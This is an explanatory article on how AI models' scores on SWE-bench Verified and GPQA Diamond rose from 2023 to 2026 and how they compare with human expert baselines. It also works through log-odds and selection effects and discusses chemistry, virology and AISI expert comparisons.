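# How fast AI models are meeting human baselines on SWE-bench Verified and PhD-level science tests

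## The two tests and how they are scored

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), lists as its first takeaway that several leading AI models now "meet or exceed human baselines on PhD-level science questions" and that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rose within a year from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline.

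The wording changed as the claim spread. In *Inside the AI Index*, the institute's summary for general readers, Lynch (2026) referred to human "capabilities" where the report refers to human baselines. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* described the software result as a jump from 60 to nearly 100 percent but left out the baseline, so a reader could easily conclude that models now solve almost every task. In the report's chapter on technical performance, however, Stanford HAI reported that the best model solved about 76.8% of tasks in February 2026, and listed software engineering among the areas where models were still below the human baseline.

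The confusion comes from the use of two scales, the raw score and the normalised score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. A model's raw score is the percentage of tasks it gets right, and a human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. For its headline chart, Stanford HAI divides the best model's raw score by the human baseline to get a normalised score, where 100% means equal to the baseline. On the science test, the best raw score in 2025 was 93%. Stanford HAI uses an expert baseline of 81.2%, so the normalised score was about 115%. On SWE-bench Verified, a raw score in the seventies and a normalised score near 100% can both be right only if the human baseline is well below 100%.

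### SWE-bench Verified

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Each project has a repository, which holds its files, and usually a list of issues, where users report bugs or request features. To fix an issue, someone submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and a maintainer (a developer who decides which changes enter the project) merges or rejects it. A merged pull request provides most of what an exam question needs: a description of the problem, the code before the change, a fix that the project accepted, and often some new tests, which are short programs that check whether the software behaves as it should.

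To build the *SWE-bench* benchmark, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, then ran those tests on the code before and after each fix. They dropped any case where no test switched from failing to passing, or where the software would not install and run, which left 2,294 tasks.

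In each task the model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the whole repository as it stood before the fix, which averages about 438,000 lines of code. It has to return a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change and how. The model does not see the tests or the human developer's original change, known as the gold patch. Gold patches average only about 33 lines, in one or two files, so finding the right place to edit is a large part of the work. Jimenez and colleagues found the models of 2023 especially weak at this.

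The evaluation software automatically applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests already passed on the old code and must still pass, which checks that the patch has not broken anything else. A task gets credit only if every test in both groups passes, and there is no partial credit. The patch does not need to resemble the gold patch to count as solved.

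Under this scoring rule, a bad test can fail a correct solution, and the original SWE-bench had many bad tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue was that one function ignored a setting that users could supply. But the hidden test also required a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature is being phased out) in the exact wording the developers had chosen while discussing the pull request. A model given only the issue had almost no chance of passing, even if it fixed the problem.

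To weed out such cases, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 developers with Python experience review a random sample of 1,699 tasks. The developers first had to pass an entry test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled by hand. Three developers then separately graded each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue description was and on how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject a valid solution. The worst of the three grades counted, so a 2 or 3 from one developer was enough to remove a task. Any other major flaw also disqualified it.

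The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the sampled tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and in all 68.3% of the sample was removed. OpenAI thought the rule was probably too strict, but accepted losing some sound tasks to be more confident in the rest. Some faulty tasks still got through. From the roughly 540 remaining tasks, OpenAI kept as many as it could of those that would take a developer more than an hour, then added others at random to reach 500. These 500 tasks are SWE-bench Verified.

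Most of the tasks are short. The reviewers estimated that a developer would need less than 15 minutes to work out and write the fix for 196 of the 500 tasks, and more than an hour for only 45. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, found that nearly half the tasks come from one project, Django, a toolkit for building websites.

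### One task from start to finish

One of the Django tasks is `django__django-11099`. SWE-bench identifiers give the repository's owner, its name and the pull request number, so this one refers to pull request 11099 in the "django" repository owned by "django". The task concerns how Django checks a new username.

Django performed this check with a regular expression, a compact pattern that a piece of text either matches or does not:

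`^[\w.@+-]+$`

The `^` marks the start of the text and the `$` marks its end. The square brackets list the permitted characters (letters, digits, the underscore and the signs `.`, `@`, `+` and `-`), and the plus sign after them means "one or more of these". So "jean-marc" matches, but "jean marc" doesn't because it contains a space. Robert Grosse pointed out a little-known quirk of Python in his bug report *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. In Python, `$` also matches just before a newline (the invisible character that ends a line) at the very end of the text. Django would therefore accept "jean-marc" followed by a newline, which could look identical to "jean-marc" on a web page.

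Grosse also suggested fixing the problem by starting the pattern with `\A` and ending it with `\Z`. In Python, `\Z` matches only at the very end of the text, so the check rejects a username followed by a newline. During review, the Django developers found that `\A` and `^` behave the same way here, and they went back to `^`. The gold patch, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces, therefore only replaces `$` with `\Z`. It makes this change in two lines of one file, because Django has one username check for plain English letters and another for all alphabets.

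A model taking the test sees the title and body of Grosse's report, including his suggested fix, but none of the later discussion. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the run. The model starts in a sealed-off Linux environment that contains the Django repository. A prompt gives it the issue, lists its tools and the limit on how much text it can use, and tells it not to modify the tests. The model then takes one action at a time, such as running a command or editing a file, and sees the output before choosing the next. For this issue, it might search the repository for "UsernameValidator", open the file that turns up, change the two patterns, try a few names in Python and stop. Epoch AI blocks internet access during the run and deletes the project's history after the issue, because that history contains the human solution.

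A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and prompts and runs it in a loop. A model cannot edit a repository without one, so every SWE-bench Verified score measures a model and a scaffold together. SWE-bench's developers run all the models in the same bare scaffold, which offers little more than a command line, to compare the models themselves more fairly. Their full leaderboard also accepts far more elaborate systems, including some that make several attempts and review them before submitting one.

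When the model has finished, the hidden tests run. Debian's *test_validators.py*, a copy of the test file from a later Django release, shows what they look like. One test passes only if the check accepts every name in a series of good ones, including "joe" and "René", and raises an error for every name in a series of bad ones, including "o'connell" (apostrophes are not allowed) and "trailingnewline" followed by a newline. The old code accepts the name with the newline, so the test fails. With `\Z` in place, it passes. A patch that rejected every name would fail on "joe". The file also contains tests of Django's password rules, which are unrelated to the bug. Such tests are meant to catch patches that break something elsewhere.

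A model that simply copied Grosse's suggestion, with `\A` at the front, would produce a patch that differs from the gold patch. It would still pass, as intended, because both patterns accept and reject the same names. The example also shows how much help an issue can contain. Brand and Denain note that other researchers have criticised such hints as leaked solutions. They disagree, arguing that good bug reports often propose a fix and that many projects ask for one. That seems a fair defence of the test's realism, but because the issue already contains the answer, the model only has to find the file and make the edit correctly in this task.

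### GPQA Diamond

The science test, GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), works more like a school exam. "Google-proof" means that someone outside the field should not be able to find the answers with a search engine. Stanford HAI describes the questions as difficult and text-only, with similar answer options and several steps of reasoning required. The full set has 448 questions, written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry.

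GPQA Diamond, the part of GPQA that AI companies usually report, contains 198 questions. Epoch AI calls it a higher-quality and challenging subset, which reflects how the questions were chosen. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that a question was included only if two independent experts in the field had both answered it correctly and most of the skilled non-experts who tried it had answered it wrongly. The non-experts had unrestricted use of the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. An official answer that two experts reach independently is probably right, and a question that skilled non-experts miss even with web access probably requires real knowledge of the subject.

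The following question is invented, and easier than most of the real ones, but it has the same format:

> A plant has four copies of each chromosome, and each of its sex cells receives two of the four at random. Two copies carry the gene variant for purple flowers and two carry the variant for white. One purple copy is enough to make the flowers purple. If the plant fertilises itself, what fraction of its offspring will have white flowers?
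>
> (A) 1/4  (B) 1/6  (C) 1/16  (D) 1/36

The answer is D. Four chromosomes can form six different pairs, and only one pair consists of the two white copies, so one sex cell in six carries only white copies. A white-flowered plant needs two such cells, so its probability is 1/6 times 1/6, or 1/36. Each wrong option matches a plausible mistake. Someone who applies the rule for ordinary plants, which have two copies of each chromosome, will pick 1/4. Someone who stops after calculating the probability for one sex cell will pick 1/6, and someone who assumes the first chromosome goes back into the pool before the second is drawn will pick 1/16.

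Scoring takes no judgement. Inspect's *GPQA*, a version of the test for an open-source evaluation toolkit from the UK government's AI Security Institute, instructs the model to reply with a single letter from A to D and then computes the share of correct letters. The reasoning behind a letter doesn't affect the score, so a model that reaches the right letter by mistake scores the same as one that worked it out.

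GPQA Diamond questions have four options, so blind guessing yields 25% on average, or about 50 of the 198 questions. On SWE-bench Verified, guessing yields close to zero, since a random edit to a large repository will practically never fix a bug. Equal raw scores on the two tests therefore do not mean equal success. A score of 40% on SWE-bench Verified means 200 repaired bugs, while 40% on GPQA Diamond is only 15 points better than chance. One question on GPQA Diamond is worth about half a percentage point, and one task on SWE-bench Verified is worth a fifth of a point.

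GPQA Diamond is saturated, meaning that the best models score so close together, near the maximum, that the test no longer separates them. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists the leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI at 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70% as of 1 September 2026. First and third place are about one and a half questions apart. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, no longer runs the benchmark on new releases.

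## How scores rose from 2023 to 2026

When Jimenez and colleagues published the original SWE-bench in October 2023, the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the 2,294 tasks, or about 45. A search program picked out files that shared words with the issue, and the model had to write its patch from those files in one attempt, without being able to explore the repository.

That 1.96% is not directly comparable with the scores of 2026, because the set of tasks changed in between. According to OpenAI's August 2024 announcement of the Verified subset, GPT-4o with the same scaffold solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the Verified tasks. OpenAI had removed tasks, many of them faulty, and that alone doubled the score. The record for SWE-bench Verified therefore starts at 33.2%.

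### Software tasks: from 33% to 96%

The table lists the main records on SWE-bench Verified, as the companies that built the models reported them.

| Date | Model | Raw score | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded version) | 49.0% | Anthropic |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 71.7% | OpenAI |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | OpenAI |
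| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | Anthropic |

Scores more than doubled in the last five months of 2024, then rose much more slowly. In February 2026 OpenAI pointed out that the record had moved only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. GPT-5 scored 74.9% in August 2025 (on 477 of the 500 tasks, as Epoch AI notes), and Neural Intelligence's *Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) dates the release of the 80.9% model to 24 November. Nobody reported a higher score for more than four months after that. Anthropic's next large model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 80.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6%, so the three models are within one or two tasks of each other.

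Scores on SWE-bench Verified appeared to have reached a ceiling. OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. It put much of the blame on faulty tests and leaked answers, and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

About six weeks later the record rose by 13 points. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (a developer's description of its models and the tests it ran on them) reports that Mythos Preview solved 93.9% of the tasks and its successor, Mythos 5, solved 95.5%. Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards that hand some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, scored 95%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports a new record of 96.0%, averaged over five runs.

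Web score trackers also list Claude Opus 4.7 at 87.6%. The technology site All Things How gives the same figure in its summary of the model's system card, and so does jc-aiwiki, which reproduces a table from the Opus 4.8 card. Opus 4.7 never held the record, because it came out in mid-April 2026, after Mythos Preview. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) dates the release of Mythos Preview to early April.

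Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small group of users, so most people saw a more gradual rise, from 80.9% with Opus 4.5 to 87.6% with Opus 4.7, 88.6% with Opus 4.8 and 95% with Fable 5 in June. The record score jumped in April, while the best score among publicly available models rose mainly in two steps of between six and seven points each, one in April and one in June.

All of these numbers come from the developers' own runs, and other people's runs can give different results. Stanford HAI's best score for February 2026, 76.8%, is four points below the one Anthropic had reported three months earlier. An independent series run the same way throughout would show how much of the 2026 jump is due to the models, but Epoch AI changed how it runs its series on 12 February 2026. It overhauled its scaffold, its test environments and its limits on how much text a model may use, and scores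 rose significantly as a result. Epoch AI re-ran the key models, and its chart now leaves out the older results by default. The difference between a score it published in 2025 and one from the spring of 2026 therefore includes the effect of the overhaul as well as any progress in the models.

### Science questions: from 39% to 96%

On GPQA Diamond most of the rise came earlier, and nothing comparable to the jump of April 2026 followed.

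| Date | Model | Raw score | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | about 39% | OpenAI |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 50.4% | Anthropic |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.4% | Anthropic |
| September 2024 | o1 | 77.3% | OpenAI |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 87.7% | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 93.8% | Google |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 94.4% | OpenAI |
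| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | OpenAI |

The GPT-4 figure comes from the paper that introduced the test, and it is only 14 points better than guessing. The biggest single gain, 18 points, came with o1, the first of OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Its successor o3 added another 10 points three months later.

The o3 result makes progress in 2025 look slower than it was, because OpenAI announced the score in December 2024 but did not release the model until April 2025. Competitors took most of 2025 to pass that score. In March 2025, the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, 2025) compared the leading models of the time, though not o3. With one attempt per question, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 84.0%, ahead of Grok 3 at 80.2%, o3-mini at 79.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 78.2%. With several attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose to 84.8% and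 Grok 3 to 84.6%, so mixing the two kinds of score could change the ranking.

Scores for Google's models give a steadier picture of that year. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 86.4% by the time its successor appeared, according to VentureBeat, and Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (2025) gives 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer, got 93.8%. The AI tool directory There's An AI For That dates the Deep Think result to February 2026, but Fortune (2025) published the same score on 19 November 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro followed in December with 93.2%. These results fit Stanford HAI's figure of 93% for the best score of 2025.

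From February to April 2026, the leading models scored within 0.2 points of each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 94.3% in February, GPT-5.4 Pro 94.4% in March and Claude Opus 4.7 94.2% in April. The record rose by 0.6 points, or about one question, between November and April, and rose again at the end of the summer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 96.0%, which is 190 of the 198 questions. OpenAI used the best result from any reasoning-effort setting, which slightly favours its model. GPT-6 Astra was released in early September, when Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reported its results on a different test.

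### Where the record breaks off

Both series of scores end in the summer of 2026, although the models have kept improving. Anthropic declared GPQA Diamond saturated in June 2026 and said it planned to stop reporting it. The July system card for Opus 5 has no section on GPQA Diamond. It still gives the SWE-bench Verified score in the text, but the chapter's opening summary table lists only the other versions of SWE-bench. In September, OpenAI still reported a GPQA Diamond score for GPT-6 Astra but gave none for SWE-bench Verified.

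By the end of the year, the newest models had no published score on either test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) compares that model with its rivals on more than a dozen benchmarks, but not on SWE-bench Verified or GPQA Diamond. Google DeepMind's comparison table for the two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, also omits both. No score for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had been found by early December 2026. OpenAI had stopped using SWE-bench Verified long before, but it may just not have published a GPQA Diamond result yet. The 96% at the bottom of each table is therefore the last reported record, and the best models of December 2026 could well score higher.

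### Progress in log-odds

Percentage points per year work reasonably well for reading these tables in the middle of the scale, but badly near the top, where few points are left to gain. Going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of a model's errors, while going from 90% to 100% removes all of them. Measured in points, progress on any test must slow to nothing as scores approach 100%, even if the models are improving as fast as ever.

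Statisticians often deal with this by converting a percentage into log-odds. If p is the share of tasks a model gets right, written as a fraction, the odds are p/(1−p), the number of successes for each failure. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 60% is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 successes per failure, and the natural log of 1.5 is 0.41. At 80% there are 4 successes per failure and the log is 1.39. At 94% there are about 15.7 and the log is 2.75. A score of 50% becomes zero, and lower scores become negative.

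A rise from 60% to 80% adds 20 points and 0.98 in log-odds, while a rise from 80% to 94% adds only 14 points but 1.36 in log-odds. The second rise is larger in log-odds because it removes more than two thirds of the remaining failures, while the first removes half. One extra point adds 0.04 to the log-odds around 50% and about 0.18 around 94%.

| Test and period | Raw score | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
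|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Aug 2024 to Aug 2025 | 33.2% to 74.9% | 41.7 | 1.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Aug to Nov 2025 | 74.9% to 80.9% | 6.0 | 0.35 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Nov 2025 to Apr 2026 | 80.9% to 93.9% | 13.0 | 1.29 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Apr to July 2026 | 93.9% to 96.0% | 2.1 | 0.44 |
| GPQA Diamond, Nov 2023 to Dec 2024 | 39% to 87.7% | 48.7 | 2.41 |
| GPQA Diamond, Dec 2024 to Nov 2025 | 87.7% to 93.8% | 6.1 | 0.75 |
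| GPQA Diamond, Nov 2025 to Sept 2026 | 93.8% to 96.0% | 2.2 | 0.46 |

The slowdown that OpenAI described also appears in log-odds. The record rose by 0.35 in the six months up to February 2026, compared with 1.79 in the twelve months before that, so the pace fell by more than half. The slowdown may have begun before late 2025, though. The o3 preview had already reached 71.7%, or 0.93 in log-odds, by December 2024, and GPT-5 was only 0.16 higher nearly eight months later. On this reading, the slow period covers most of 2025, and scores rose faster in the autumn than in the rest of it.

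The record rose 13 points from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview in 2026, less than the 16 points it gained between August and October 2024, when it went from 33.2% to 49.0%. In log-odds, however, the 2026 gain was about twice as large, at 1.29 compared with 0.66. Opus 4.5 failed about 95 of the 500 tasks, and Mythos Preview failed about 30. Even the 2.1-point gain between April and July 2026 was larger in log-odds than the 6-point gain of late 2025.

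That last comparison also shows the method's weakness, which is that log-odds magnify small differences near the top. The 6-point gain on SWE-bench Verified in late 2025 came from 30 tasks. On GPQA Diamond, the rise from 94.4% to 96.0% is also 0.35 in log-odds, but it came from three questions. Wrong official answers or lucky guesses on three questions could therefore bend the curve as much as a real advance would.

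Guessing causes a different problem for low GPQA Diamond scores, because the formula gives models credit for the 25% they would get by chance. A common correction subtracts 25 points from the score and divides the result by 0.75, so that blind guessing scores zero on average. With this correction, the gain from GPT-4 to o3 grows from 2.41 to about 3.1, while the gain from o3 to GPT-6 Astra hardly changes. Early progress on the science test was therefore even faster than the table shows.

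Extending a straight line through the log-odds of past scores would have underestimated the recent rise in the SWE-bench Verified record. In February 2026, a line based on the previous six months would have predicted a record of 93.9% around the end of 2027, but reaching that score took only six weeks. A line based on the faster year from August 2024 to August 2025, starting from Opus 4.5, comes closer but still predicts only about 89% for early April 2026. The record changes when a company has finished a stronger model and chooses to publish its score, and earlier scores contain very little information about when that will happen.

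There is no strong reason to expect a straight line. The log-odds might rise in step with a model's ability if all the tasks were equally hard, but SWE-bench Verified mixes many quick fixes with a few tasks that would take a developer hours. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's score a lot if it brings many similar tasks within reach, and a bigger improvement after that can raise it only a little.

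The curve also doesn't show why scores rose, because a better model, a better scaffold and leaked answers all push it up in the same way. The scores don't carry over to other tests either, even closely related ones. Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified but 80.3% on the harder SWE-bench Pro.

Finally, a straight line in log-odds approaches 100% without reaching it, so it always leaves room for more progress. Opus 5 scores 96.0%, failing about 20 of the 500 tasks on average. Another gain like that of April to July 2026 would raise the score to about 97.4%, or seven more tasks. Whether a model can solve seven of the remaining tasks depends on how many have tests that a correct solution can pass, and the formula treats all of them as solvable.

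## How well human experts do on PhD-level science questions

The normalised score of about 115% on GPQA Diamond depends on Stanford HAI's expert baseline of 81.2%, and other sources use lower ones. OpenAI cited 70% in a review of two years of progress up to GPT-5.2, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a public leaderboard, lists 65%. The best raw score of 2025, 93%, is 133% of OpenAI's baseline and 143% of Artificial Analysis'. All three baselines describe people with PhD-level training, but the people or the questions differ each time.

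### Who took the test

GPQA's creators asked two experts in the relevant field and three skilled non-experts to answer each question. These validators' main job was to check the questions, and the human scores are a by-product. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that has collected human baselines from many benchmarks, the experts had a PhD in the question's field or were working towards one. The non-experts had the same level of training in a different field. The experts earned almost $100 an hour on average, and the non-experts could earn large bonuses for correct answers.

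Before any questions were filtered out, experts agreed with the official answer 65% of the time and non-experts 34%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* also gives a corrected expert figure of 74%, which it describes as the score without flawed questions. However, the correction is for the experts' own mistakes. In about a quarter of the cases where an expert disagreed with the official answer, that expert later explained what they had done wrong, and counting those cases as agreement adds about 9 points. So 74% is an estimate of how many questions have an answer that experts accept. The 65% figure is better for comparison with a model, because a model gets no credit for admitting a mistake afterwards.

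On the 198 Diamond questions, the same two groups scored 81.2% and 21.9%. The remaining baseline comes from *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), for which OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored 69.7%. A news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* gives the score as "just under 70%".

| Who answered | Which questions | Score |
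|---|---|---|
| GPQA's expert validators | Whole pool, before filtering | 65% |
| GPQA's non-expert validators | Whole pool, before filtering | 34% |
| GPQA's expert validators | Diamond | 81.2% |
| GPQA's non-expert validators | Diamond | 21.9% |
| PhD experts recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | 69.7% |

Artificial Analysis compares the human score in the first row with models' scores on the Diamond questions, so the people and the models answered different sets of questions.

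The expert score also combines the work of many specialists, since physicists answered the physics questions and chemists the chemistry questions. A single scientist who took the whole test would be a non-expert on most of it. If a third of the questions were in that person's field, and the averages for the whole pool applied, the expected score would be a third of 65% plus two thirds of 34%, or about 44%. Claude 3 Opus scored 50.4% on Diamond in March 2024, so models probably overtook the typical individual scientist well before they overtook the combined specialists.

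### How the choice of questions changes the human score

Diamond's questions were chosen partly based on the validators' answers, and most of the questions they got wrong were left out. Their score on Diamond is therefore probably higher than it would be on the unfiltered questions.

Diamond includes questions that both experts answered correctly and questions that one expert answered correctly while the other made a clear mistake. The second group is why the experts' score is 81.2% rather than 100%. If 81.2% is the average of the two experts' scores, both were right on about 124 of the 198 questions and only one was right on the other 74.

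An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two experts each answer the same 200 questions, half of them easier and half harder. Each expert has an 80% chance of getting an easier question right and a 50% chance on a harder one. The test's creators keep all the questions that both experts got right, plus half of those that only one got right, because the other expert had made an obvious slip on them.

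| | Easier | Harder | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in the pool | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Experts' score on the pool | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Kept because both experts were right | 64 | 25 | 89 |
| Kept although one expert slipped | 16 | 25 | 41 |
| Questions in the final test | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| The same experts' score on the final test | 90% | 75% | 84% |
| New experts' expected score on the final test | 80% | 50% | 68% |

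The original experts appear to improve from 65% to 84%, although they haven't answered any questions again. New experts of exactly the same ability would score about 68%, slightly above 65% because the final test contains a larger share of easier questions. The other 16 points come from the original experts' good luck, which the selection preserved. The gap resembles the real one between 81.2% and 69.7%, though partly because of the numbers chosen for the example.

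Selection pushed the non-experts' score down in the same way, since a question could enter Diamond only if most of them had missed it. Because of this, skilled people with web access scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing, so the figure doesn't measure what an educated outsider knows. If all three non-experts had guessed blindly on every question, and the creators had kept only questions that at most one of them got right, they would have scored about 17% on those questions.

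It is harder to say how much of the 11.5-point gap between the two groups of experts comes from selection, because OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of experts, how long they had, or whether each stayed within their own field. A chemist answering questions from a distant branch of chemistry would lose points for reasons unrelated to selection. The requirement that non-experts fail also removed easy questions, which makes Diamond harder for new experts than the expert rule alone would.

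Still, neither the models taking the test nor OpenAI's experts influenced which questions were included. In principle, that makes the experts' 69.7% the fairer comparison, though far less is known about how OpenAI obtained it.

### When models passed each baseline

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI published its experts' score of 69.7% together with higher scores for two models. The finished o1 got 77.3%, and o1-preview, an early version released to users that day, got 73.3%. Stanford HAI credits o3 as the first model to exceed the higher expert baseline of 81.2%, with a score of 87.7% that OpenAI announced that December. Both dates hold up, so the 11.5-point difference between the baselines changes the date when models overtook experts by only about three months.

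If only released models count, the delay is about twice as long, since Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 81.2% in March 2025 and o3 came out in April. The choice of baseline made little difference because scores were rising unusually fast at the time.

o1-preview's lead over OpenAI's experts in September was less certain than the finished o1's lead in December. o1-preview led by 3.6 points, or about seven of the 198 questions. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its own GPQA Diamond runs (the typical size of the chance variation in a score) at around 2 to 3 points. The finished o1 led by about 15 questions.

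The combined score also hid large differences between fields.

| Field | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| Biology | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| Chemistry | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| All questions | 73.3% | 77.3% |

OpenAI did not break down its experts' scores by field. If they did about equally well in all three fields, o1 was far ahead of them in physics, roughly level in biology and a few points behind in chemistry. "AI beats PhDs at science" was therefore a generous reading even of this one test. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD in all respects, only that it was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve.

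Later models are ahead of human experts whichever baseline is used. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test independently, measured GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, 15 points above the highest human baseline.

### Chemists, virologists and the AI Security Institute's experts

Other projects have compared models with scientists under different conditions, and the human scores vary a lot more than they do on GPQA.

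ChemBench, published in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025, has more than 2,700 questions based on typical chemistry courses. Körner's *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry* reports that a University of Jena team compared AI models with 19 experienced experts. For part of the study, the experts could use Google and chemistry software, while the models had to answer from memory. The team also tested two AI agents with tools, but they did worse than the best models without tools.

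The 19 were a convenience sample. *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, an account from inside the project, says the researchers worked in a chemistry department and invited colleagues to take part. They built a website that drew the molecules, which were stored as strings of text, and gave participants a leaderboard. The account doesn't mention payment. It also refers to the participants as chemistry PhD students, so at least some of the "experienced experts" were still in training.

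Many models beat those students, and the leading ones did better than the humans on large parts of the test. Only the humans were allowed to use search, which should have favoured them, so the result is more convincing. But the models were overconfident, which a score that counts only correct answers does not measure. On questions about NMR spectra, which chemists use to work out a molecule's structure, the models gave clear answers that were sometimes fundamentally wrong, while the chemists hesitated.

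ChemBench has also been poor at separating stronger models from weaker ones. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) cites scores of 61% for GPT-4o and 64% for o1, although o1 scored much higher on GPQA Diamond. Many of the questions are multiple choice, and a model can often eliminate the wrong options without working through the chemistry. These scores come from 2024 models, so they show that models had passed this group of chemists by then, but not how large the lead is now.

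The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, covers problems that come up in laboratory work. According to *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark*, virologists with PhD-level training wrote and checked the questions, some of which involve images or practical knowledge that people usually pick up in the lab. When the test appeared in 2025, all but one of the most capable AI models of the time beat the human average.

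The Virology Capabilities Test compares models with human experts more carefully than GPQA does in one respect. Each virologist answered questions from their own specialities, with internet access, and the researchers compared the model with that person on exactly those questions. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* gives the experts' average as 22.1%, a low score that can't be explained by questions from outside their fields. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% overall and did better than 94% of the virologists on their own sets of questions.

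The format partly explains these low scores. Some of SecureBio's tests require the person or model to pick every correct statement from a list. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the virology test among many others, gives credit only for an exact match, so someone who understands most of a problem but misjudges one statement gets no credit.

In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on the full set of 322 questions. It scored 52.0%, the highest of any model SecureBio had tested, and beat every expert who had taken the test. The Beam report of November 2026 also gives 52% for its own model, but only on the questions without images. That score tied for third among 13 models, so the best models had moved further ahead by then, at least on the text questions.

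The third comparison comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which keeps its questions private and requires written answers, so guessing helps little. In its first published results, AISI (2024) divided the questions into basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry and biology automation, which requires detailed knowledge of laboratory robots. The advanced questions draw on specific research papers or laboratory experience.

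Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking* reported that the human experts had web search and up to an hour. Three of the five models did about as well as the experts, though all five did worse when asked to write code for laboratory robots. Those results came out in May 2024, four months before o1 outscored OpenAI's experts on GPQA Diamond.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is dated 18 December 2025 in the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) and covers models released up to that October. It uses two sets of more than 280 questions each. The human baselines, 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, come from people with a relevant PhD or equivalent professional experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. AISI gives their qualifications beside the results but not their number or pay. It reports that a model first beat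 the biology baseline at the beginning of 2024. By 2025 the best model was 60% above that baseline, with chemistry some way behind but catching up.

AISI also tested models and experts on troubleshooting failed experiments. Models first beat the experts on written questions in mid-2024, and on questions that included photographs, for example of bacterial colonies in a dish, in mid-2025. Other language models graded the written answers, and AISI says that checking such graders is still a significant part of its work. If the graders were biased toward the way models write, the models' lead would look larger than it is.

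"60% above the baseline" means 1.6 times 38%, or a raw score of about 61%. Normalised scores like this can't be compared between tests, because the highest possible score depends on how well the humans did. On GPQA Diamond, a perfect score is only 123% of the 81.2% baseline. On the virology test, GPT-5.5 reached about 235% of the experts' average while getting almost half the questions wrong.

### A checklist for human baselines

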